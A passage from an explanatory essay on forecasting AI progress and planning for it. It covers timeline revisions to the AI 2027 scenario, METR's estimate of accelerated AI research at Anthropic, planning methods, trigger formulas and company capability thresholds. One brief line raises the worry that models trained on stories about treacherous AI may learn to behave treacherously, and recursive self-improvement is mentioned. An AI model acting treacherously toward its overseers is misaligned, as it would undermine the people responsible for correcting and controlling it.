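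Newspapers reported the move to later dates. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), drawing on The Guardian, reported in January that Kokotajlo had changed his mind and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The earlier date, 2027, had only been the most likely year, and Astral Codex Ten had given Kokotajlo's median as 2028 on publication, so the forecast had not slipped by seven years, as a reader could easily conclude. The project publicly corrected such misunderstandings later that month.

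Part of the delay came from a new forecasting model and part from slower progress. Events played a larger part in the return to earlier dates in April 2026. METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and coding agents had impressed Lifland in real use.

The November revision was much larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI (2 to the power 0.8 is about 1.74) and calculate that events are five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. Nine months earlier, it had lagged furthest behind the scenario.

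The August model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026, even with the settings of its most aggressive forecaster. Stretching or shrinking the timeline could not correct an error that large, so the revision used only the simulated futures in which AI reached that speed-up in November. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the date later, because it ruled out many of the futures with the fastest growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

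Unlike a single multiplier, filtering uses all of a model's assumptions about how one development affects another. But if fewer than 400 of 10,000 simulated futures remain after filtering, the new forecast is based on the model's least typical runs. The surprise may also mean that the model is wrong, and the authors could not determine why the model had failed.

Progress may also have sped up less than METR estimated. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would put AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.4 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the report was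 missing too much, and a METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, who agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Zvi adds that people surprised by the report should have revised their views months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. This is a fair criticism of anyone who waits for one dramatic source, though the companies' own statements deserve less weight than an outside study.

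### When to abandon a path

By late 2026, the measures no longer gave a consistent answer on whether AI 2027 was ahead of events or behind them. In a central path from the scenario's original model, AI completes coding tasks of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, with 80% success by the end of 2026. METR's best figure for public models in November was 27 hours with 50% success. If the figure for 80% success is still about a fifth of the figure for 50%, it is roughly 5 hours. Closing the gap would take four to five doublings, or about 16 months at the recent pace. The true gap is probably smaller, since METR's new tasks are harder and companies have better models that they haven't released.

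*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that forecasters should set such projections aside and start again from records of real work. The AI Futures Project concluded from other evidence that its scenario had been too slow. When one measure is five months ahead and another more than a year behind, no single multiplier describes both, and averaging them would hide the difference. The planner should ask whether the measures are linked as the scenario assumes. AI 2027 assumes that AI speeds up research largely because it can do long coding tasks alone. If AI is speeding up research without being able to do those tasks, the scenario gives the wrong cause for a speedup it predicted correctly.

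When an event in a scenario doesn't happen, that is a reason to rewrite the parts that depend on it. In AI 2027, the theft of the American model follows China's merger, and fear of China then pushes the American leaders to race ahead. Nothing suggests that the merger is merely late, so moving it to 2028 would preserve the plot without evidence. The scenario also gives its leading company a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. In February 2026 the project estimated the real lead at zero to two months, which would give a company much less room to slow down on its own. The scenario's central idea, that AI speeds up AI research, doesn't depend on China's merger or a long lead, so a planner could keep it and rewrite the politics.

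A falling multiplier is another warning. Suppose a milestone is due after 24 months, and after 12 months events have reached only month 6 of the path. The pace is 50%, and the new date is month 48. If the path is sound but slow, events should reach month 12 of the path after 24 months, and the date should still be month 48. If they have reached only month 8, the pace has fallen to 33% and the date has slipped to month 72. The pace over the past year alone was 17%, which would put the milestone at month 120 if it continued. Something the scenario left out is probably holding progress back, and the planner should look for it before stretching the dates again.

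It is also possible to reject a scenario too soon, on the basis of a single measure. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, four months after AI 2027 was published, tdko noted that it could do 25-minute tasks with 80% success, while the scenario's graph showed four hours by the end of the year. The line on the graph was probably the one with the error, so this was weaker evidence against the scenario's curve than it seemed. Six months later, the corrected path was on schedule.

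A match between events and a scenario's early stages is weak evidence for the scenario too. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and an enormous leap afterwards. Many people who reject the leap also expected the ordinary progress, so seeing that progress is little evidence for the scenario. Newman argued that the two views differ little before AI reaches the level of top experts, although Lifland expects some useful evidence before then.

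### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Readers who act on a forecast can make it come true or prevent it. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster is self-defeating. A scenario about a race with China could be self-fulfilling if officials who believe it decide they must race. A related worry is that AI models trained on stories about treacherous AI will learn to behave that way. The AI Futures Project titled a July 2025 post "We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy".

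AI 2027 had influential readers. US Vice President JD Vance mentioned it in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI arms race with China, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. AI 2040: Plan A, published by the same team in July 2026, is their attempt to prevent what AI 2027 described. In it, the United States and China agree to pause the most advanced AI research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale because it needs world leaders to set aside politics and personal interest. None of this shows that AI 2027 has changed what any government or company did.

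A scenario that influences events is harder to grade. If governments agreed to a pause in 2027 and no superintelligence followed, the authors could say that their warning had worked, and critics could say that it had never been needed. Any failed forecaster can claim that a warning worked, so it is best to state beforehand what conditions a forecast assumes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Its earlier published notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters were assuming that there would be none.

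An overall forecast has to include the probability that the scenario's condition will hold. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by 2028 if nobody slows development, a 10% chance if governments do, and a 30% chance that they will. The overall probability is 45% (0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%). If more governments are persuaded by reading the scenario and the chance of a slowdown rises to 60%, the overall probability falls to 30%, although neither conditional forecast has changed.

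Graders should score only the forecast whose condition came true, so they need to define a slowdown by something people can check, such as a law that caps the computing power used in any training run. Without such a definition, the forecaster could call a single delayed release a slowdown and withdraw the forecast.

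## Tying signals to decisions

The ministry can track its indicators, revise its dates every six months and still act too late if nobody has agreed what to do when an indicator moves. Planners can settle this in advance in several ways. One is to start from an existing plan and look for what could make it fail.

### Assumption-based planning

*Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), by James Dewar and colleagues, describes a method that researchers at RAND developed for the US Army. The planner lists the assumptions a plan rests on and picks out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would force a change if they did. For each of these, the planner names a signpost, an event or measurement that would show the assumption failing.

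Suppose the ministry considers the Slow path the most likely. It plans to start work on its retraining scheme in 2036 and open it in 2039, when a quarter of software jobs would be gone under that path.

| Assumption | Signpost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software jobs hold up until the late 2030s | Software employment falls by 5% in a year | Start work on the scheme at once |
| The scheme takes three years to set up | A pilot course opens six months late | Start six months earlier |
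| Programmers who lose their jobs can move to other office work | Vacancies in accounting and administration fall too | Add wage insurance |

The planner also looks for actions that make an assumption more likely to hold and actions that limit the damage if it fails. The ministry could sign early agreements with colleges so that three years is enough. It could also draft the necessary law now, in case jobs disappear sooner.

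People rarely list assumptions they do not know they are making. Shell's forecasters in 1971 probably would not have written down that oil would stay cheap. It helps to have someone who expects a different future read the draft and point out its unstated assumptions.

### Adaptive pathways

A plan can also specify in advance when to change direction. In the adaptive pathways method, the planner sets out a sequence of actions, works out the conditions under which each stops being good enough, and marks the points at which to switch to the next. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues gave the method its best-known form in 2013, using the Rhine delta as their example.

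London's flood defences are an example of this approach. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from tidal surges since 1982, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise this century. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, first published in 2012, therefore starts with maintaining and raising the existing defences, and leaves open whether to improve the barrier or build another. After a review, the agency set 2040 as the deadline for that choice and 2070 as the date by which the result must be working.

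Suppose, to use invented figures, that the present defences can cope with another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres in that time, so work must start when the rise reaches 45 centimetres. At 10 millimetres a year, work must start at 30 centimetres. The engineers therefore have to measure how fast the sea is rising, but they don't have to predict its level in 2100.

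Early steps can rule out later ones. If developers build houses on the only good site for a new barrier, planners can no longer build it there, so they may pay to reserve the land even though they might never use it. The labour ministry would face the same problem if it signed a ten-year contract for courses that teach only programming. A shorter contract might cost more per student but would let the ministry switch to training people to check software if events followed the Contested path.

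### Robust decision making

The ministry still has to choose its first step. It can use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed in the 1990s and 2000s, to find an option that does acceptably across many futures. The option that works best in the most likely future may do very badly in the others.

The table gives the invented net benefit of three options on the ministry's three paths, in millions of pounds.

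| Option | Slow (likeliest) | Fast | Contested | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until job losses appear | 40 | −100 | 30 | −100 |
| Start the full retraining scheme now | −30 | 90 | −40 | −40 |
| Start a small scheme that can expand | 25 | 50 | 20 | 20 |

Waiting is best on the Slow and Contested paths. The small scheme is never the best option, but it is the only one that never loses money. Another way to compare the options is by regret, the gap between an option's result and the best result available on the same path. The largest regret is £190 million for waiting, £70 million for the full scheme and £40 million for the small one.

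In a full analysis, a computer runs each option through thousands of futures and identifies the conditions in which the option fails. The analysis might show that the small scheme loses money whenever expansion takes more than two years. The ministry could then arrange for extra teachers in advance and rerun the analysis. Without a computer model, officials can do a rougher version by hand. *AI Scenarios 2030* invites policy teams to ask what each of its scenarios would mean for their own area.

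The answer depends on which futures the planner includes. If someone added a path on which AI did every office job by 2029, all three options might fail, and comparing their worst results would no longer help. The planner also has to say what counts as acceptable before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to choose a standard that a favourite option meets.

Probabilities can still help with the choice. If the ministry sets the Contested path aside, as it did when weighing its indicators, the small scheme does better on average than waiting if the Fast path is more than 9% likely. The full scheme does better than the small one only if that probability is above 58%. The ministry would put the chance of the Fast path at 11% without the report on month-long projects and 43% with it. Both estimates fall between 9% and 58%, where the small scheme is the right choice, so the report by itself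 would not change the ministry's decision.

The report and cuts in junior hiring would together justify the full scheme if the cuts were independent of the report (69%), but not if they were partly a reaction to it (50%). Before paying for an indicator, a planner should check that at least one possible reading would change the decision.

### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger is the indicator value at which a planned action or review starts. It has to come early enough for the action to take effect in time. With a steadily rising sea the calculation is a subtraction, but AI capability has been growing exponentially, so the planner has to divide:

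> trigger = level of concern / 2^(lead time / doubling time)

Suppose a government worries about AI that can complete software tasks of 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and the safeguard it wants takes 18 months to put in place. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's time horizon doubles five times in 18 months, which is 32-fold growth. The government must start when the time horizon reaches 1,000 ÷ 32, or about 31 hours.

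| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32-fold | 31 hours |
| 5 months | 12-fold | 82 hours |
| 7 months | 6-fold | 168 hours |

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours for public models, just short of the first trigger of 31 hours. On the fast trend, those models would reach it about three weeks later, and unreleased models may have reached it already. On the 7-month trend, the government could wait until 2028.

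*METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 post, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year (the 3.6-month rate) would slow in 2026 or 2027. Growth had not slowed by November. If the government plans for the slow trend but growth follows the fast one, it starts work when models reach 168 hours, and they reach 1,000 hours nine months later, when the work is half done. If it plans for the fast trend but growth follows the slow one, the safeguard is ready 17 months before anyone needs it.

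Measurement delays also add to the lead time. If evaluators take three months to test a model and officials take another three to agree on what the result means, the lead time rises from 18 months to 24, and the trigger falls to about 10 hours. Public models had passed that level by February 2026, when the UK government's figure for them was 12 hours.

All of this assumes that the task length at which the danger begins is known and that growth stays steady. A government should also define its level of concern and its trigger using the same set of tasks, because time horizons differ between METR's tasks and everyday work.

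### False alarms and late action

An early trigger gives more time but is more likely to start something unnecessary. The balance depends on what each mistake costs. Let F be the cost of acting when there was no need, and L the extra loss from failing to act when there was. Acting is worthwhile, on average, when the probability of the danger exceeds:

> F / (F + L)

For the ministry's small scheme, F is £15 million (40 − 25) and L is £150 million (50 + 100), which gives the 9% above.

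Sarma and colleagues set out the argument about these costs in the case of AI. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, the harm will be obvious and people will know whom to blame. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will still have its experts and testing laboratories, which are useful anyway. The opposing argument is that acting early does real harm that is hard to see. Rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never pursued. Someone who points to a large enough catastrophe can also justify almost any spending.

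If the ministry discovered hidden costs that doubled F to £30 million, the threshold would rise from 9% to 17%. This is a reason to start with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as training staff to evaluate AI, and to demand more evidence before imposing rules that are hard to withdraw.

Noise in the indicator causes false alarms too. Suppose the ministry takes a reading every three months, and each has an independent 5% chance of falsely passing the trigger. Over three years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. If the ministry waits for two high readings in a row, the chance drops to about 3%. But the second reading takes another three months, during which capability grows by almost 80% on the fast trend. To keep the same lead time, the government that chose 31 hours would have to lower its trigger to about 18 hours.

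The right trigger also depends on the type of policy. Unlike a security agency, a labour ministry can wait for effects on jobs before it acts. But Sarma and colleagues add that waiting works only if the means of helping workers already exist. New benefits and training programmes can take years to legislate, so a ministry that waits for layoffs before designing them will leave people without support when they need it. Support for research needs no trigger and should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it is expensive.

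### RAND's two triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

The first trigger had probably not been met by late 2026. It requires models to handle tasks that take two working weeks, or 80 hours, and public models could complete tasks only about a third that long with a 50% success rate. If the recent pace continues, they will reach 80 hours around May 2027. AI is even further from the trigger when measured by records of real work, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* treats as better evidence.

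Yet someone could argue that the trigger was met a year earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in late 2025 that its model Claude could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a whole workplace chat app. A skilled engineer might need weeks to write such an app, and RAND's wording doesn't specify a success rate, so a single success could count.

The second trigger is closer to firing, though nobody outside the companies can measure it. According to METR's report on the doubled pace at Anthropic, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI was mainly assisting researchers, with some signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

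Research can double in pace without AI doing half of it. The pace would double if AI took over half the work and people did the rest at their old speed, but it could also double if AI helped with every task and finished none alone. The Indian Express reports that people still directed the research, although staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. Models also remain weak at some kinds of judgement that research needs. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

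Sarma and colleagues warn against tying a fixed response to any such indicator. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy much. People argue about what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. These are good reasons to avoid automatic rules, but plans can still include specific dates and numbers. A trigger can require officials to meet within two weeks and publish a decision, without dictating what they decide.

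### Thresholds inside AI companies

AI companies have gone further than governments in writing down triggers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has "High" and "Critical" levels for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The designation requires OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards.

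OpenAI had said beforehand that Astra might reach this level, so the threshold provided some early warning. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement abilities. The biology and cybersecurity tests include some for the Critical level, but the self-improvement tests cover only the High level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how thresholds can change. The 2025 version allowed the company to release a model that had passed a capability threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, the company had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected.

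The person who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had read the old version as a promise to pause alone if necessary. Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but the author accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. In April Anthropic also reworded its threshold for AI research and said this did not significantly change the policy's substance.

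*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet that threshold. The first is that a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that the company makes, or expects to make, two years of normal progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
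|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that progress has sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its share prospectus warns that it may notice a large acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past |
| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

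The dispute was partly about very small differences. By METR's calculation, the figures in Anthropic's private August report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the line had not been crossed in July. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the later evidence showed that it had. The dispute was about the early warning rather than an immediate danger, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe.

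Anthropic also compares its pace with a specific baseline, the fastest pace it has sustained without much help from AI. If new staff had once raised the pace by 25% for a long period, progress at twice the original pace would be only 1.6 times the baseline, and the threshold would not be met. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes one of the company's founders, Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it hard to say exactly how much.

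Anthropic was right to let expectations count, because test scores show a faster trend only after researchers have done the faster work. If the company crossed the threshold in mid-July, it took nearly four months to say so, about as long as the time horizon has recently taken to double. But outsiders cannot check an expectation without seeing the forecast behind it, and Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much it expects them to speed up its research.

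The safeguards meant to accompany the threshold include better protection against theft and much closer monitoring of AI development inside the company. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

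The threshold may not have caused the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the October prospectus already mentioned a delay of more than a month, so Anthropic had decided on one at least two weeks before it declared the threshold met. It also objects that outsiders never saw the original start date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. It accepts that some delay probably happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

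Six weeks is also short compared with the time that safety work may need. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows by about 30% in six weeks. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If a safeguard needed five years, the formula above would put the trigger for 1,000-hour tasks at 35-second tasks, a level AI passed long ago. Watching indicators more closely would not solve this, so the remaining choices are to start at once, find a quicker safeguard or slow the technology down.

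*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes independent evaluators inside AI companies and legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. If the evaluators could publish their findings, they would address the complaint that each company judges its own threshold.

### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

All these methods are based on the assumption that thinking through several futures helps people decide. According to Crawford, the aim of scenario planning is to challenge participants' view of their organisation's surroundings and make their thinking more flexible. A few experiments have tested whether it achieves this.

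Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports experiments in which business students estimated ranges for uncertain quantities. Working with scenarios tended to widen their ranges, which suggests that it made them less overconfident. Schoemaker argues that scenarios correct one bias with another. A detailed story makes an unlikely future seem more believable, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this counteracts people's tendency to consider too few possibilities.

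Widening a range improves it only if it was too narrow. Wider ranges help a forecaster whose 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time, but they make the forecasts less informative if the original ranges already contained it nine times out of ten.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) that scenario planning reduced framing bias among management students and improved the measured quality of their decisions. People show framing bias when they judge the same option differently depending on its description. For instance, a manager may accept a plan that "saves 80% of jobs" but reject the same plan when told it "cuts 20%". The students made their decisions in an exercise, so no one could observe the decisions' results in practice.

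In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015), Shardul Phadnis, Chris Caplice and colleagues asked experienced practitioners to judge investments in transport infrastructure before and after using scenarios. The practitioners' confidence did not consistently fall, so the study does not support a simple claim that scenarios cure overconfidence. Their opinion of an investment tended to move in the direction the scenario favoured, and after considering several scenarios they preferred more flexible investments.

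That preference suits a technology whose pace is uncertain, but flexibility costs money. On the Slow path, the ministry's expandable scheme earns £15 million less than waiting, and on the Fast path it earns £40 million less than the full scheme. The experiment shows that scenarios can lead experts to prefer flexible options, but it does not show that those options are worth the extra cost.

None of the three studies followed real decisions for long enough to see whether they turned out better, and doing so would be difficult. Suppose half of major decisions succeed without scenario planning and 60% succeed with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 390 organisations in each group, assigned at random, and would then have to wait years for the results. Crawford also cites the management scholar Thomas Chermack's point that organisations usually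 customise their exercises, so the 390 would not all receive the same treatment. Shell's experience cannot show whether scenario planning improves decisions, because Shell is a single company with nothing to compare it with.

The experiments did not test triggers either. A large organisation could test them more cheaply by asking a random half of its project teams to write down in advance what evidence would make them change course. After two or three years, it could compare how soon each group acted when its assumptions failed, and how often each acted without needing to.
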